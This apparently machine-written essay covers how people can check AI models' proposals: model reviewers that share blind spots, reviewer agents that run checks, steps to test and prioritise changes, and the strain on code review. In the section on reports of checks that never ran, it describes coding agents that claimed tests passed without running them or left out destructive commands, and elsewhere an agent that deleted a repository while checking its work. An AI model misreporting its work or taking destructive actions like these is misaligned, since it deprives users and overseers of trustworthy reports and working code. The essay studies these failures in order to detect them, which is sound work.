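| Three | about 1 | about 50 |

The last column cannot fall below 50, however many reviewers the user adds. A single test on an input that exposes the blind spot would help more than adding reviewers.

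In practice, models that review the same answer often make the same mistakes. Iyengar used data in which eight models judged 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted about half of them. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the answers would have been accepted by at least six judges, but the actual share was a third.

Asking for more opinions therefore helped little on these problems. Wrong answers passed 50.7% of the time with one opinion and 53.4% with a majority vote of nine, while right answers passed 93.1% and 95.5% of the time. Extra opinions helped more on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where about a quarter fewer wrong answers passed with a majority vote of nine than with one opinion. Voting reinforces the majority's judgment, so it helps when most judges can identify the error.

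Lu and colleagues, whose study found the smallest gains when models checked their own answers, also compared reviewers from the same family (models with the same name and developer, such as Qwen3) with reviewers from other families. They measured a reviewer's usefulness by its gain:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

In the example with 1,000 proposals, 90% are right before the review. If the reviewer accepts every correct proposal, 900 of the 920 proposals accepted by an independent reviewer are right, a gain of 7.8 percentage points. With the blind spot, 900 of the 960 accepted proposals are right, a gain of 3.8 points.

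Gains were largest when the reviewer came from a different model family. Models were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves, from their own family, and from any model whose solutions resembled their own. Better problem solvers were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but were more useful for checking models from other families. The study covered 37 open models from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the effect may differ for current models.

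A user who wants a second opinion should therefore choose a model from a different developer, though the two models may still make some of the same mistakes. A team can test the reviewer directly on past errors. If the team has recorded 30 contradictions and 9 of the proposals were wrong, it can show the reviewer those 9 without revealing the outcome. A reviewer that accepts 6 of them adds little, although 9 cases give only a rough estimate. The team should include some correct proposals too, because a reviewer that rejects everything would catch all 9.

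### Reviewers that run checks or name an error

A reviewing model can run checks as well as give an opinion. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave a second model access to a coding agent's files, where it could run its own checks but couldn't change the work. The second model sent its findings to the agent, which then made repairs. Across seven coding models, four versions of this review increased the share of tasks solved by an average of 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on Terminal-Bench and 3.9 to 6.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

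Without prompting, the agents seldom checked their changes as they went. In the researchers' logs, a recognisable check followed 6.2% to 13.6% of the turns in which an agent edited files. Making the agent look again before it could finish also helped, and on SWE-bench Verified the best version matched the gains from a separate reviewer. But it increased costs by roughly half or more on both benchmarks, while the reviewer increased them by at most 25%.

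The reviewer was always Qwen3.7-Plus. On Terminal-Bench, the two Qwen models gained more from it on average than the other five did, the opposite of what one would expect from the study by Lu and colleagues. This is possibly because a bad command fails whichever model runs it. But the comparison is weak, because the two Qwen models also gained a lot on that benchmark from simple reminders to check their own work.

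Checks can also do damage. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max deleted a code repository to prepare for another test, which removed a script that the finished system needed. The agent failed the task, which it had passed without the instruction to check. Running checks on a copy is safer.

When nothing can be run, as with most written proofs, the user can ask the reviewer for one specific error instead of an overall verdict. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this on research-level mathematics. It measured how well a model separated bad cases from good ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.68 when it judged whole solutions and 0.90 when it judged whether a particular suspected error was real and serious.

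OSVerify, the tool that found mistakes in 11 of OpenAI's preprints, searches a proof for possible errors, then examines each one separately. The second step is necessary because a model that has to find errors will also invent some. OSVerify reduced the number of invalid solutions that people had to review by 46% on average compared with taking votes on whole solutions, while wrongly rejecting about as few valid ones.

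Naming a specific error helps the user in the same way. If a reviewer says the program returns yes for the list [4] and the target 8, the user can test that in a few seconds, and the result doesn't depend on the reviewer's judgement. If the reviewer says only that the program looks unreliable, the user still has the whole program to check.

*Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) tested a model on 21 proofs that experts had already judged. The model caught 8 of the 10 invalid proofs when it gave an overall verdict. When it had to write out the justification for every step, it caught all 10 but failed to confirm 3 of the 11 valid ones. With so few proofs, the difference between 8 and 10 could be chance. In one of the valid proofs it failed to confirm, the model objected to the assumption that a group was "linear", which specialists in that field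 take for granted. The objection was still useful because it named an assumption that a reader could look up.

### Reports of checks that never ran

An agent that works alone for an hour usually ends with a report, such as "I fixed the bug and all tests pass." *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 162 reports (37.2%), at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. These claims include wrong technical explanations and exaggerated success, so the share of reports that described a check that never ran must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

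In one session, a user was getting errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and said they would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, which showed that the agent's claim was wrong. The new code was skipping every instruction to create a table because each one began with a comment.

In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) compared coding agents' final messages with their command logs. He counted runs in which an agent claimed that tests passed without having run any, failed to mention a destructive command, or edited files and said almost nothing about it. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in 5 of 18 runs and Anthropic's Claude Code in 2 of 18. Most of the 14 set-ups he tested never did.

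Some false reports are honest mistakes. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception, counts a false report as deceptive only if the records show that the agent knew about the failure or the missing check. Whether the agent knew matters for judging it, but a user about to install the program needs the same evidence either way.

A log is better evidence than a model's report. A model can write "all tests pass" whether or not it ran any, but the log is written by the software that carries out the agent's commands, so an entry for the test command normally appears only if the command ran. The agent must not be able to edit the log, and the user also needs to check the order of events. If the agent ran the tests at 10:05 and changed the program at 10:20, the logged pass is real but applies only to the earlier version.

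Rerunning the tests avoids that problem because it checks the final version on the user's own computer. It often takes one command and a few minutes. But it doesn't show that the tests are good, so the user still has to check that the agent didn't delete or weaken them.

For a long session, a model can help compare the report with the log. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra both and asked it to find unfaithful claims. A more detailed method directed the model to the kinds of false claim they had seen before. It scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points more than the simple request. A useful answer quotes the claim and the log entry that contradicts it, so that the user can compare the two.

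Users can also ask a model to report failures. *Truthgate* (2026) gave a small model programs whose tests could not all pass, and used separate software to rerun the original tests and record every file change. When the instructions included "If the tests cannot all pass, say so", the model reported the failure in all 12 runs. Without that sentence, it declared the job done in 4 of 12 runs, though it disclosed the problem each time. This is too little evidence to show that the sentence makes reports more honest, but adding it takes seconds.

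### What a checkable proposal contains

When a model suggests replacing a user's method, it can supply most of what the user needs to test the claim: an input on which the old method fails, the expected result, a command or calculation the user can run, and a note of what remains untested. The table shows this for two of the running examples.

| | Using the formula to bill 100 invoices | Using the double loop to find a pair |
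|---|---|---|
| Input on which the user's method fails | The invoice file, where the invoices for £37 and £62 are cancelled | A list of 10,000 entries with no matching pair |
| Expected result | £4,951, where the formula gives £5,050 | Both programs answer no, but the old one takes about 2.5 seconds and the new one a small fraction of that |
| What the user can run | Look up the two invoices, then subtract 37 and 62 from 5,050 | A script that times both programs on the same new list and compares their answers |
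| What remains untested | Whether customers owe a fee for cancelling | The company's real lists, and lists designed to slow the hash set down |

The failing input matters most because it turns a general criticism into something the user can try. It should be as small as possible, unless the claim is about speed. If the model can't find any input on which the old method gives a wrong answer or takes too long, it should say so, because any remaining reason to prefer the new method may be a matter of taste.

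The user has to be able to confirm the expected result without the model's program. In the billing example, the user can do this with the file and a subtraction. If the model had only reported the £4,951 that its new program produced, the user would be checking the program against its own output.

The command should run the old method and the new one and print both results, because a script that compares nothing could still print "check passed". The command should also be short enough to read, because the user will run it on their own files.

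The list of what hasn't been tested is the part a model can most easily leave incomplete, since it can't list a possibility it hasn't considered. The user can compare the list with the log. If the list includes only cancellation fees, but the log shows that the model ran the program on three of a hundred invoices, the user should run the other 97 before sending any bills.

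## What the user needs in order to check

Even if a model gives the user a small failing input and a command to run, the user may be unable to judge the result. They need to recognise a wrong answer, which is easier if they had an answer in mind before the model gave its own. They also need time, which runs short when models propose changes faster than people can read them.

### Knowing what a wrong answer looks like

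Different checks need different knowledge. A user can run the old and new pair-finding programs on the same lists without understanding hash sets. They only need to know that a list with one invoice can't contain a pair, which someone who handles invoices all day may see sooner than a programmer would.

Experience with code mostly helps people decide where to look. A programmer who has met this kind of bug before will try a target that is twice one of the entries, while a beginner may try ten lists that all happen to work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers were much better able to evaluate and debug AI output, and access to AI widened the gap. Experience can also make people trust AI output too little. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes work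 by Susanne Gaube of University College London in which this sometimes happened with highly experienced users.

A model's proposed method often involves something the user has never used, so even an experienced programmer is a beginner with it. Choudhuri (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, surveyed 331 developers at Microsoft about what AI let them do that they couldn't do before, and 36.9% described work they could not have done themselves. Those developers then had to judge that work.

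### Learning a library with an assistant

This problem would shrink over time if people learned a new method while the model helped them use it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested whether people learn this way. The study recruited 52 programmers who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had coded for at least seven years.

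Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, such as writing a timer that prints each passing second while other functions run. Half of them, chosen at random, could also use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind Trio.

The group with the assistant averaged about 50% on the quiz. The other group averaged about 65%, based on the reported gap of 4.15 points out of 27, though Anthropic, which supported the research, gives 67%. A gap this large would be unlikely if the assistant had no effect (p = 0.010). People with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, which could easily be chance, although four of the 26 people without it ran out of time on the second task.

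The gap was largest on the debugging questions, probably because the group without AI had more practice. The median participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the group with AI. A typical Trio mistake is to leave out `await` before a one-second pause. Python then prepares the pause but never carries it out, and the program continues with only a warning. Someone who has worked out why their own timer didn't wait is more likely to spot the missing word in a model's code.

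The experiment measured how much people learned about something new, so it doesn't show that using a model weakens skills they already have. The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so the gap in scores may not last. Participants earned a flat fee and were told to work as fast as they could, whereas someone who will have to maintain the code has more reason to understand it. The quiz also didn't test whether participants could judge a proposed method. On the other hand, Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning further, because agents leave the user even less to do.

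According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), AI help repeatedly improves immediate performance in controlled experiments, while later performance without help stays flat or falls. But the paper does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale, because companies' records of AI use don't show what people can do alone.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Among ordinary users, a stronger sign of AI use in practice records was associated with slower improvement. There was no such association among users linked to the rosters of two elite contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest and the International Olympiad in Informatics. The researchers suggest that these contests select for people who use AI alongside practice rather than instead of it.

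### Ways of using the model that preserved learning

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted people with the assistant into six groups by how they had used it.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
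| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked it to find errors or confirm the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI, and the other 12 averaged about 33%. So people can use a model and still learn. But the researchers didn't assign people to these patterns, and the more curious or capable participants may have chosen to ask questions. Those people might have scored well above 69% without the assistant. Comparing the better half of one group with the whole of the other also biases the result in the assistant's favor.

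People who kept asking the model to check their code were the slowest and learned the least, though there were only four of them. Someone who wants to be able to check the next proposal could instead ask what the set contains at each step of the hash set program. They could then predict the program's answer for [4] and a target of 8 before running it. A wrong prediction shows them what they haven't understood.

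### An answer before the model's answer

A user who has already worked out an answer can notice when the model's is different. In the earlier example of a model that is right 90% of the time and a user who is right 80% of the time, their 260 disagreements include 80 of the model's 100 errors. Checking 260 questions at random would find 26 errors on average. But if the user reads the model's wrong answer first and accepts it in half of the cases where they would have been right, they will notice only 40 of the model's errors.

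Cognitive forcing means making people think before they can accept an answer. The most direct form has them commit to their own answer before they see the model's. Other forms make them wait or go through a checklist.

In an experiment published in 2021, Zana Buçinca of Harvard and her colleagues tested obstacles of this kind on 200 people recruited online. When a simulated AI system gave deliberately wrong suggestions, people who faced the obstacles did better than people who received explanations, according to Communications of the ACM. However, they disliked the obstacles, and those already inclined to think hard benefited most. Obstacles can also reduce the use of good advice, as in the study of delays that Vasconcelos and colleagues described. They are therefore easier to justify for high-stakes work such as billing software than for trivia questions.

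In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, every student gave an answer before the model argued with them. Even so, the model persuaded 67% of them to give up a correct answer when they had feedback on its good record. The experiment can't show whether answering first helped, because every student did so, but it does show that a prior answer gives little protection when the user can't test which answer is right.

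It is therefore more useful for users to commit to tests they can run. Before asking for a better way to match payments, they could write down "[4], target 8: no" and "[4, 4], target 8: yes". This takes less than a minute and, if the expected answers are right, gives them two tests that the model's explanation can't influence.

### Checking code against one's own plan

In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance*, Saghi, Huang and Chattopadhyay (2026) observed 20 students, nearly all postgraduates, each work on four programming tasks. The students could use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant running GPT-4.1, on two of the tasks and had no outside help, including web search, on the other two. The core idea was correct in 32 of the 40 solutions with Copilot and 18 of the 40 without it.

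The students spent less time coming up with ideas when they had Copilot. One said that with a model, "I could just stop thinking at any moment". Some complained that Copilot returned a complete program when they had asked only for help with ideas, and that reshaping a nearly finished solution felt harder than accepting it.

Sixteen of the 20 participants had Copilot write most of the code. Eleven of those 16 still read the code to judge its quality and confirm that it followed the approach they had in mind, though researchers were watching them. Saghi and colleagues don't report how many errors the participants caught this way, so we can't tell from the study whether reading the code worked better than running tests.

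Comparing code with a plan works well for catching a silent change of method, such as the loop that replaced the invoice formula. It is less useful when the model openly proposes another method, because even correct code will differ from the user's plan. The user then needs an idea of what the result should be. One student who let Copilot do most of the thinking checked this way, by seeing whether the output matched what the question asked for.

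Having colleagues solve the problem too may add less independence than it seems to if they all use similar models. In the algorithm tasks, the average measured distance in meaning between students' valid solutions was about 45% smaller when they used Copilot than when they worked alone. Only two of the questions allowed this comparison, and there was no reliable difference in the application design tasks.

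### Review when output doubles

Knowledge and a prior view are little use to a reviewer who has 40 changes to approve before lunch. One study examined a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests (program changes that a colleague normally reviews before they go in) per engineer within a year. Most pull requests are changes that someone wanted rather than a model's suggestion of another method, but both take time from the same reviewers.

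The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the starting level. In the researchers' preferred model, a developer's use of AI accounts for only part of this increase, a rise to about 1.5 times the starting level.

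The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies these percentages to every 100 pull requests the company had in early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
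| A person reviewed it and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People were therefore commenting on more changes than before, but the number merged without any human review had grown about ninefold. Automated review covered about 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month while their silent approvals roughly doubled, which suggests that their time for close reading had not grown with their workload. Some of those silent approvals may have come from careful reviewers who found nothing to say.

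Each change also took longer to read. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. Changes the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author.

The company strongly encouraged the use of AI tools and set no limit on spending for them, so the shift may be smaller elsewhere. But developers at a large multinational company described similar pressure in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026). They said that more and larger pull requests, some from authors who handled them carelessly, led to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), an article about the publisher's own report on software releases, also calls manual review the bottleneck and says bugs in AI-written code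 are harder to spot because the code looks so polished.

### What flat revert rates show

The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly, whereas it should have risen if less human review had let many more bad changes through. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next one or two weeks. He and colleagues reasonably treat both findings as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. Automated reviewers may have caught some of the errors that people used to catch.

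A team reverts a change only when someone notices the problem. Suppose 4% of changes are faulty and the team notices and reverts half of them, so it reverts 2% of all changes. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 8% and the team now notices only a quarter of them, the revert rate is still 2%, but the faulty changes left in the program have risen from 2% of all changes to 6%. These numbers are invented, but weaker review could plausibly cause both the rise in faulty changes and the drop in the share that the team notices.

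Some faults also take longer than two weeks to appear, and teams often repair a faulty change instead of reverting it. Bug fixes per developer at the company grew to 2.6 times their earlier level, while all pull requests grew to 1.8 times theirs by the same kind of estimate. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. Revert rates don't measure whether the code has become harder to maintain, or whether anyone at the company still understands it.

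### Which proposals to check first

The cost rule treats each check separately, but a user with half an hour and four proposals has to choose between them. They can divide the loss that each check would prevent on average by the minutes it takes. In the notation of the rule, that is

(1 − p) · d · L / c

The table uses invented but plausible figures.

| Proposal | Chance it is wrong | Loss if wrong | Errors the check catches | Time to check | Loss prevented per minute |
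|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New formula for bills | 10% | 5 hours | 80% | 10 min | 2.4 min |
| Hash set for matching payments | 10% | 2 hours | 95% | 5 min | 2.3 min |
| New structure for the customer database | 20% | 50 hours | 30% | 2 hours | 1.5 min |
| New layout for an internal report | 30% | 10 min | 90% | 5 min | 0.5 min |

It is better to check the formula and the hash set first, which takes 15 minutes. The proposal most likely to be wrong is the report layout, but it isn't worth checking, because five minutes of work would prevent less than three minutes of loss. A user who started with the largest possible loss would spend the whole half hour reading a quarter of the database proposal.

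The remaining 15 minutes aren't enough to check the database proposal, and accepting it unchecked would lose the user ten hours on average. Even with the full two-hour check, the average loss would be seven hours. The user should keep the old database for now and look for a better check, such as running a week of real work on a copy with the new structure. Putting off a proposal often does little harm, but users with a long queue of unread proposals can easily forget that they can do this.

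The ranking also changes if a machine can do part of the checking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) recommends checking for each kind of error with the simplest mechanism that can detect it. Using type checkers and comparison scripts then frees people to work on questions that can't be settled with these tools, such as whether customers owe a fee for cancelling.

He and colleagues advise teams to decide in advance which changes can go in without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. A team could also pick one in 20 of the unreviewed changes at random and check them thoroughly. If the sample contains more errors than expected, the team's estimate of p was too high, and some of the changes it has been accepting unread need review.
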